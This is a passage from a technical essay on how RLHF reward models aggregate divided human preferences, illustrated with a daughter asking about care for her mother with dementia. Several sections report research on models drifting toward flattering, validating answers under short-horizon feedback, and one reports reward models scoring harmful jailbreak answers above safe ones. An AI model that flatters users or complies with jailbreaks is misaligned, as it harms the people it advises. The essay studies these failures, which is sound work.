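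The finding about individuals is more secure. People who are allowed to accept several answers usually do, which a forced choice would have hidden. But the team told participants in the instructions that there was no single correct answer, which may have led them to accept more answers. The sample was also small, and the team had picked prompts likely to divide people. Chua and colleagues also report that position A in the list looked dominant when they kept only the winners, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, although the three positions won majorities about equally often. No answer had a clear lead on 44 prompts, so some of that dominance may come from how they broke ties.

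Separate ratings don't show which of two acceptable answers a rater would rather receive, and a strict rater's "acceptable" may mean more than a lenient rater's. A developer can ask raters to judge each answer and then choose between them. The nurse would mark A and C acceptable and choose A, while the man who disliked both would reject both and choose A, so their entries would no longer look the same.

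### Why raters disagree

Most public preference datasets have either one rater per comparison or a single merged label, which makes disagreement impossible to study. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. HelpSteer2's developers had left the pairs with high disagreement out of their main release. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

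The team then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
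| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual outlook, not careless rating. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses these results to warn that treating all disagreement as error would hide real differences in values. But most of these disputes concern taste or the meaning of a request. Only those about refusals come close to the hard case in care, where people weigh values differently. We can learn little about disputes over a mother's independence from disputes over bullet points.

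Specialists' disagreements look more like the hard case. The physicians who split over treatment decisions had all read the same facts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing of AI for mental health, attributes its experts' disagreement to different frameworks and norms. A developer who learns to handle disagreement on everyday requests may therefore learn mainly to handle differences in style.

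### How reward models score contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better, and keep large gaps for pairs on which they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. On the MultiPref dataset, the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the answer the model scored higher averaged 0.79 for pairs on which raters agreed and 0.80 for contested pairs. It averaged 0.82 for pairs where some raters strongly favoured one answer and others strongly favoured the other.

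Those models had learned from majority votes. Training on every individual vote brought the averages down to 0.67 for agreed pairs and 0.66 for contested ones, so the models became less confident about everything and still did not separate the two groups. When Zhang and colleagues used small gaps in score to pick out contested pairs, they did slightly worse than a coin toss. (The next section explains what fitting one score does to divided votes.)

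Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of the pairs where they agreed. In another test, where requests left out something important, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user to clarify. Answer C does some of each, and a judge that scored this way would reward its account of the trade-off more than its question about the mother.

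In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 pairs from six datasets and had three annotators decide whether each prompt had one correct answer or several. The annotators judged that 106 prompts had several, and also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer, but only at 0.57 on prompts with several.

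Part of that drop could be an artefact, because correlations shrink when most estimates are close to an even split. But the average error also grew, from 16 to 26 percentage points. A bigger worry is that three people were guessing what a crowd would want, and there was no crowd data to check their guesses against.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by having a larger language model judge each training pair ten times. They then changed the training to require a wide gap between the reward model's scores only where the ten judgements agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and barely changed on the others. The method assumes that one model's repeated answers vary roughly as people's do, which was not true of the models that answered physicians' dilemmas the same way all ten times.

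Both studies date from 2024 and used reward models that are small by today's standards. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) later found the same weakness in a wider comparison of language models, reward models and AI judges. When people gave several answers to an open-ended question similar average ratings, reward models gave those answers different scores. The models' ratings also matched human ratings less closely where annotators disagreed.

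### Clicks without a preference behind them

This section has so far assumed that each click records a preference, though in little detail. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many responses are not preferences at all, and that developers should establish what a response means before they debate how to combine it with others.

One possibility is that the rater has no view. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same policy question months apart. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues found an example in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from 75 countries. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the model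 offers to help.

Other raters form a view only when someone asks for it. Psychologists call these preferences constructed, because people build them from whatever stands out at that moment. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate, although the two rates are equivalent. Similarly, a rater may prefer Answer B for the daughter after reading about neglect in a care home, but Answer A after reading about a fall. Each choice reflects something the rater cares about, but neither reflects a settled ranking.

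Raters in a third group have stable views, but they are judging different things. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. They may agree about what the daughter needs and disagree about Answer C only because they read that word in the instructions differently. Raters can also reward qualities that nobody asked them to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred answers that agreed with the user and thought assertive answers were more factual than they were.

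Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Non-attitudes appeared only on greetings, thanks and factual questions. Of the four cases that involved contested values, three were constructed preferences and none were non-attitudes. Because the team selected cases for their inconsistency, the numbers don't measure how often raters are inconsistent. They suggest that raters of care questions are more likely to have shifting views than no views.

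*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold a choice they have just made. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, Wu secretly swapped the answers and presented the rejected one as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate. But some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so failing to object does not prove that they had no preference. Participants also saw only one answer while explaining their choice, which made the swaps harder to spot.

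### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters' errors did not cancel out the way random noise largely would in a big enough group. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

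The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. The team also simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, those drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

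The direction of the shift matters more than its size. Consistent raters judged the prompts more harmful, so removing the others makes the data stricter. Whether this improves the data depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme and compared the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random groups of the same rater's scores. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. PluriHarms includes a question about how a school records grades and another about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. A careful rater may score these far apart and look inconsistent, while someone who gives every prompt on the theme the maximum score looks consistent. The filter may remove people who are more discerning, or simply more permissive, along with people who click at random. The team leaves open whether such filtering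 would produce a better reward model.

### Telling disagreement from noise

The cheapest way to check a rater's consistency is to ask the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items hidden repeats, with at least 20 other items in between, which would add about 5% to the cost. People who click at random will often change their answers, but so may people who face a hard choice. If moving and staying are on a par, a thoughtful rater may choose A in one session and B in the next and be right both times. A developer who discards that rater loses one of the few people who saw that the question had two good answers. Rating each answer separately would help distinguish the two kinds of rater, because the thoughtful rater should mark both A and B acceptable both times, while a random clicker's verdicts would still change.

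Another test is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts that made the same request in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it. This test depends on someone judging that two wordings are equivalent, and a single researcher judged all the pairs. In care, small changes of wording often matter. A rater could reasonably hear doubt in "she says she wants to stay at home" but not in "she wants to stay at home".

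A rating can pass both tests and still be wrong. A small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues included a question from someone in Geneva whose ageing parents kept falling. The model's answer recommended the local Area Agency on Aging, an American institution. Raters who didn't know this could mistakenly like the answer every time, under any wording. Repeating the ratings also won't reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, since each applies their own meaning consistently. To find that out, developers need to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

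Some developers look for contradictions instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and removes them. It accepts a disagreement as real when one rater calls two answers good and normal and another calls them good and bad. Both raters still put the same answer first, so this definition leaves out the dispute between A and B, where raters put different answers first.

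Asking raters for reasons can uncover a misreading or a missing fact, but Wu's participants gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. The usual check on a reward model, how often it predicts people's choices, is also too insensitive to reveal problems. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

A designer can still narrow down why raters disagree by changing what they are told or asked and collecting their judgments again. Giving them the missing facts and circumstances should end the disagreements that rest on those gaps. Replacing "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, support and usefulness will at least mean that they are judging the same things. If they remain divided and give the same judgments a few weeks later, the disagreement is probably real. One side's view may still not be legitimate, because some raters could believe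 in the supplement just as consistently.

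## How a single score turns many answers into one

Suppose a developer has run all these checks and the raters still disagree about the daughter's question. The developer then fits a standard reward model to the raters' comparisons, and the model can give each answer only one number.

In a hypothetical case, 60% of the raters rank Answer A (the move into residential care) first, Answer C (the trade-off and a question about what the mother wants) second and Answer B (staying at home with paid help) last. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the raters represent the families who will ask this question, and a first choice brings a benefit of 1.0, a second choice 0.9 and a last choice 0, C would serve both groups almost as well as their favourite.

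C's average benefit is 0.9. A's is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4. On these numbers, C is the best single answer for this group of families, but the reward model will score A highest.

### Why the scores follow a vote count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Here the hidden context is the rater's camp, because the model's only inputs are the prompt and the answers. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to such data with the Bradley–Terry rule ranks the answers by their Borda count.

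The Borda count is an old voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent version, the average probability that an answer beats another answer. The same 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C, so A wins 60% of the time on average. C loses to A by 40 to 60 and beats B by 60 to 40, so it averages 50%. B loses to both by 40 to 60, so it averages 40%.

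We can see why the theorem holds by looking at the best fit. There, raising or lowering any one score no longer reduces the loss, and setting the derivative for answer a to zero gives

Σ σ(r_a − r_b) + λ r_a = Σ p(a, b)

Both sums run over all answers b, p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and λ is a small positive number that comes from a penalty on large scores. (An answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) The right-hand side is proportional to the Borda count. If one answer has a higher score than another, every term on its left-hand side is at least as large as the other answer's corresponding term and the total is larger, so its Borda count is also higher.

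In the example, symmetry puts C at 0, with A and B at equal distances above and below it. Ignoring the tiny penalty, A's score s must satisfy σ(s) + σ(2s) = 0.6 + 0.6, which gives s ≈ 0.27 and puts B at about −0.27. These scores imply that 57% of raters prefer A to C and 63% prefer A to B. The true figure is 60% in both cases, which the fit matches only on average.

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited data, and pairs drawn uniformly at random, so that every pair gets equal weight. It also assumes that the fit can give each answer any score, which a neural network cannot quite do. The penalty is included so that there is exactly one best fit. Actual training departs from all of these assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range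 of possible answers and changes as developers collect data. The theorem is best read as describing what the method tends towards. In our example, unequal numbers of comparisons would change the scores but not their order, because A beats both rivals and C beats B.

### What the fit leaves out

The Borda count uses only the order in which each person ranks the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to replacing each person's benefit from an answer with that answer's percentile in the person's own ranking. With three answers, benefits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 become 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. This removes both the near-tie between each camp's first two choices and the steep drop to its last.

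A better fitting procedure cannot recover this information. If a second choice were worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, C's average benefit would fall to 0.1 and A would be the best answer, but every rater would still vote the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method that uses only who preferred what can always rank the answers correctly by average benefit.

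They also identify conditions under which the fitted order matches the order of average benefit. The two orders agree if individuals' departures from each answer's average benefit are independent between answers, follow the same distribution for every answer, and sometimes differ by only small amounts. These conditions fairly describe random slips by raters who want roughly the same thing. They don't hold for the daughter's question, where nobody departs from the average on C, but on A one camp departs by +0.4 and the other by −0.6, and whoever gains from A loses from B.

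Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a small annoyance, but makes low-income students less likely to see information they may need to afford college.

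Still, a rule that ignores the intensity of preferences has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and anyone can claim to feel strongly. But in care, such a rule also ignores strong preferences that reflect large stakes, such as whether a woman with dementia spends her last years where she wanted to.

### The other answers on the list

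An answer's Borda count also depends on its competitors. Suppose we add an Answer D, which says the same as C in twice as many words, and every rater ranks it just below C. C's average rises to (40 + 60 + 100) / 3, or 67%, while A's stays at 60%, so the reward model would now rank C first. Nobody has changed their mind about A or C, and A still beats every other answer head to head. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists failure to choose it as a known weakness of the Borda count.

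The change helps the better answer here, but it could just as easily have helped a worse one. A developer who samples many similar answers for raters to compare may therefore shift the scores unintentionally.

Raters can exploit the same feature. In the original example, the 40% could pretend to prefer C to B. C would then beat B unanimously and average 70%, ahead of A. The minority would get an answer worth 0.9 to them instead of one worth nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for rewarding such misreporting. An organisation with a stake in residential care might have reason to misreport, though a contractor paid by the hour has little.

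The team trained reward models on real preference data, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model received no label showing which question a rater had answered. The team then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness half. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of them, and it was also somewhat worse than the helpfulness model at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts (68.2% against 72.6%).

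### From a modest lead to nearly every reply

A's lead over C is small, and a policy that reflected it faithfully would still give all three answers often, but training goes further. As explained in the first section, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C with equal probability.

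| Answer | Average benefit | Average win rate | Fitted score | Share of replies, β = 1 | Share of replies, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60% | 0.27 | 43% | 93% |
| C | 0.9 | 50% | 0 | 33% | 6% |
| B | 0.4 | 40% | −0.27 | 25% | 0.4% |

With β at 0.1, a 60% majority becomes 93% of all replies. The effect is even stronger with two answers. If 60% of raters prefer the first, β = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split, while β = 0.1 raises the 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case.

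This second loss is separate from the one in the fitting. The fitting determines which answer the policy favours, while the optimisation determines how strongly it favours that answer. Suppose the developer knew the average benefits and used them, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, as the scores. With β = 0.1, the policy would then give C about 95% of the time. Its answers would be just as uniform, but the favoured answer would serve both camps.

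The combination can leave people worse off than no training. A model that picked among the three answers at random would bring an average benefit of 0.63. With the fitted scores, the average benefit is 0.65 at β = 1 but only 0.62 at β = 0.1, because the policy has nearly stopped giving C.

The penalty is meant to prevent this, and formally it does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the starting model does. But B's probability in the last column is about 1 in 250, too low to help the families B would suit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. Developers can raise β, but that also weakens everything else the model learns from the reward model, including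 that a supplement will not cure dementia.

### Changing the raters, the scale and the treatment of disagreement

Theory can show where information is lost, but not how much developers' choices affect real models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts related to gender. A small model without safety training had written the answers, sometimes after being told to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer's toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs.

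Some groups of raters differed systematically. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Country made no significant difference. These percentages describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves. People within the same group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity in the six groups the team compared.

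The team then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. For most experiments they used Direct Preference Optimization, which uses the same Bradley–Terry rule. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Models that learned from women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity (on a scale from 0 to 1) than models that learned from men's. Models that learned from liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models that learned from conservatives', and models that learned from White raters scored 0.046 higher than models that learned from Black raters.

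So the choice of raters affects the model's behaviour. However, a single AI judge scored every model by its own standard of emotional awareness, and Black participants might have scored the same answers differently, so the results don't show that White raters teach emotional awareness better. The team checked the judge against two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but that doesn't establish whose standard the judge shares.

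The treatment of the ratings had larger effects. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the same models before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
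| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and that a five-point scale beat a two-point scale by 22%. Both comparisons need some care. The team created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ones and dropping the neutral ones, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail, not how people respond to a coarser scale. The datasets also differ in size. Raters disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of the answers, so a dataset of unanimous cases keeps fewer than 300 of the 1,761 answers, and a model would probably learn less from it.

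Size probably does not explain all of the advantage. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. It retains how strongly people approved or disapproved. This fits the theory, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares, unlike fitting them to comparisons, recovers average benefit. The advantage therefore came mostly from keeping that strength of opinion, and only a little, if at all, from keeping each person's ratings separate.

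Another experiment compared training on separate values with training on a mix. When the team trained models on toxicity data alone, toxicity fell by 0.243. When they pooled those data with the ratings of emotional awareness, toxicity fell by only 0.159, about a third less, and emotional awareness improved no more than it did with either kind of data alone. The team also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that trains on numerical rewards, with the pooled data, and its effects were much smaller still (0.020 on toxicity).

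The main limitation for care is that the target was lower toxicity, which nearly everyone wants, so there was only one direction to improve in. Nobody tested whether a model trained on every rating would keep giving several legitimate answers, and each training run still produced one policy with one set of habits.

### Have models' answers become narrower?

If training concentrates replies as the formula predicts, a trained model should give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which covered more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means the two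 embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two related models produced the same nine words.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that similarity above 0.8 is weaker evidence of narrowing than it appears. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated questions, which score close to zero. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs, for example a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.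 Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original answers did so two to three times as often, so some narrowing remains, but much less than the first figures suggest.

They also disputed the claim that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, the river and the weaver. In responses from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used anything related to weaving. These responses show little variety, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a usable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

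Changing the prompt can undo some of the narrowing. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for an unexpected metaphor, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The models could evidently still produce the rarer answers. But a daughter who asks only what she should do will get the model's default answer.

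### The part that reward modelling explains

*Artificial Hivemind* does not establish why models give similar answers. The similarity could come from the original training text, from imitation of other models or from training on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated some of these causes by studying Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

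The version trained to reason before answering lost 62% of the original model's variety in the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers. It lost another 4 percentage points in preference training and regained 4 in the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The version trained to answer directly lost 38, 23 and 5 points in the same three stages. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Preference training therefore accounts for about a third of the total loss in the direct-answer version and very little in the reasoning version.

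Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the example answers. The reasoning version had learned from only two teacher models and had little variety left to lose when preference training began. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds, however, that imitation can leave a model either less or more varied than its examples, depending on the model and the data.

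We cannot tell from these numbers how much of the narrowing is due to reward models. Olmo's preference stage used Direct Preference Optimization, which fits no separate reward model, and its preference pairs came largely from AI systems. But the teacher models had already been trained, so some of the narrowing that the first stage passed on may have begun with someone else's reward model. The final stage shows the effect of optimisation by itself more clearly. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the reward checks only whether the answer is correct and doesn't depend on any rater's values, that stage alone removed 37% of the original variety in the direct-answer version.

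Raters also contribute to this narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. (A base model has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet gone through the later stages of training.) Even a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would therefore push towards the conventional answer.

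Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the narrowing remained in a programming test, but 83% remained in a test of following precise instructions. The same calculation cannot be done for care questions, which have no answer key. In the closest task, which used prompts from PRISM, the dataset of ratings from 75 countries, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or incoherence.

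The models that kept repeating their recommendations on the physicians' dilemmas are further evidence of narrowing, but those results do not show which stage of training caused it either. Reward modelling has been shown to lose legitimate answers and probably contributes to the narrowing that researchers observe, but current evidence suggests it is not the main cause in every model.

### In defence of a single score

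A developer might reply that any system must choose one answer to give the daughter, and that choosing it in effect ranks it above the others. Without scores, the ranking would still exist but would be hidden.

The argument is right about the reply, but it doesn't settle how to calculate the score. Average benefit is also a single number, and using it would have led to C. Having to choose one answer for this daughter also doesn't mean having to choose the same answer for every family. The argument supports scoring in general, but not the Borda count or a very small β in particular.

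A stronger defence of the single score is that it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Suppose the 60% had pictured the widow who leaves the gas on, and the 40% the woman whose husband is at home all day. If the prompt includes those details, which Siththaranjan and colleagues would call hidden context when they are missing, the raters may agree in each case. The same reward model can then score A highest for the first family and B highest for the second. Each family gets its first choice, so the average benefit is 1.0, higher than if everyone got C.

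A single score need not mean one answer for everyone, because a reward model can score each answer in light of its prompt. If the prompt states the tastes or values of the person asking, the highest-scoring answer can change with them. Including this information may well resolve many apparent conflicts between raters, and a developer should try it before building anything more elaborate.

But the daughter wrote only that her mother has dementia. Without more detail, the reward model scores the answers as it did in the original example, and the policy will usually recommend the move. Answer C asks for the missing details, but raters who compare finished replies see only the question, not the better advice that might follow once the daughter responds.

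More detail about the family also doesn't resolve disagreements between raters who agree about the family but differ over values, as when one puts safety first and another puts the mother's wishes first. A developer could add the rater's outlook as an input, and the model could then predict both verdicts correctly. But someone would still have to decide which outlook to enter when the daughter asks, and she and her mother may have different outlooks.

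Even when the prompt contains the decisive fact, a model has to learn to act on it. A score that can favour different answers for different people will do so only if the training data contain such cases and the raters notice the difference. In the test that reversed the values stated in medical cases, about three quarters of the models' recommendations stayed the same.

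## How quick satisfaction comes to outweigh other considerations

Raters can reward only what they notice, and they usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. A rater comparing answers to the daughter's question can see at once which one is clear, warm and easy to follow, but not whether the daughter will regret following it or how her mother will be sleeping in three months.

A short-horizon signal is someone's judgement of an answer before its consequences are known. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that training on such signals has made models pleasant to use, but also pushes them to validate and comply when something else would serve the user better. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make a similar case about the effects of using AI over months and years. Both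 papers draw on other people's research and report no new measurements, so their argument needs checking against experiments and records of real use.

### What a rater can and cannot see

Suppose the daughter adds that she has to tell her brother something tonight. The model could give her Answer C, which sets out the trade-off and includes a question about what her mother wants. Or it could write a message she can send to tell him that their mother is moving into residential care.

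The message is obviously appealing because it is finished and kind, and it spares the daughter an hour of staring at her phone. Its drawbacks don't appear in the text. Her brother may feel shut out, her mother may hear about the move from him, and the daughter may realise that she has announced a decision she hadn't quite made. Any reader can see the effort Answer C demands, but its benefit depends on a conversation that hasn't happened yet.

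Denton and colleagues describe the same imbalance in people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. A user feels comfort immediately and can express it in a rating, whereas dependence on that comfort builds slowly. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with AI can make someone more confident in the real one, but a person who always hands such problems to AI may lose some of the skill. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. They stress that the way developers train models is only one cause of such effects.

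Raters could try to predict the consequences, but OpenAI's team dropped its question about potential harm because answering it required too much speculation. AI judges also assess an answer before anyone has acted on it. Developers can write principles that instruct a judge to consider future consequences, but Denton and colleagues note that methods based on principles still mostly assess isolated outputs.

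### How much weight the future needs

We can give each reply two invented scores, one for how good it seems on first reading and one for how well it has served the family six months later. The message scores 0.9 now and 0.2 later. Answer C scores 0.7 now and 0.8 later. If a rater gives later effects a weight of w, compared with 1 for immediate ones, the message wins when

0.9 + 0.2w > 0.7 + 0.8w

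which means w < 1/3. A rater who gives later effects a quarter of the weight of immediate ones will therefore choose the message, although C has much the higher total when both count equally.

Training then enlarges the difference. The table shows this effect, assuming that the reward model learns these totals exactly, that the starting model gives the two replies equal probability, and that the penalty strength β is again 0.1.

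| Weight on later effects | Total for the message | Total for Answer C | How often the policy gives the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 88% |
| 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 1/3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2% |

A low weight can come from poor prediction as well as from impatience. Suppose a rater cares about the family's future as much as its present but is bad at predicting it. The rater's forecast for each reply starts from an average of 0.5 and moves only a fraction k of the way towards the true later score. The forecasts are then 0.5 − 0.3k for the message and 0.5 + 0.3k for C, a gap of 0.6k. So k has the same effect as w, and the rater prefers the message whenever k is below 1/3.

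The two shortfalls also multiply, so a rater who gives later effects half weight and foresees only half of the difference effectively counts a quarter of it, and chooses the message. Even conscientious raters may reward a quick fix because they can't tell how things will turn out.

### Why follow-up is hard to use

A developer could ask the daughter six months later how things went. By then she will have talked to doctors, to her brother and perhaps to the model on forty other evenings, and her mother's illness will have progressed. The difficulty of working out which earlier step produced a later result is called the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier over longer periods, so training follows whatever signal is plentiful. Denton and colleagues add that when researchers do measure long-term effects, the results rarely influence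 how models are trained.

Immediate ratings can outweigh follow-up ratings simply because there are more of them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 immediate ratings and 1,000 follow-up ratings, spread evenly over the replies, and fits one score for each reply to the average of them all. Later effects then have 0.01 times the weight of immediate satisfaction. To raise that to 1/3, the developer would need one follow-up for every three immediate ratings, or would have to count each existing follow-up about 33 times. The repeated counting would also magnify chance events in the follow-ups, such as a fall unrelated to the advice.

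Companies also have commercial reasons to favour the immediate signal. Anderson and colleagues list usage-based pricing, retention targets and interface metrics, which they say all reward fast interactions that keep users satisfied. Denton and colleagues point to the history of recommender systems, which pick videos or posts for people to see. Early versions were optimised for clicks, views and likes. When these proved to diverge from users' longer-term interests, platforms began to pursue "long-term value" but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. People can keep coming back to something that is bad for them, so a longer horizon helps little if the platform still measures only use.

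These incentives don't all favour the ready-made message. It could end the conversation in a minute, whereas Answer C invites a reply. A company that counted minutes of use might prefer C for a bad reason, while one that counted satisfied users would probably prefer the message. Speed and engagement favour different answers in a case like this, although Anderson and colleagues treat them as a single pressure.

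### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

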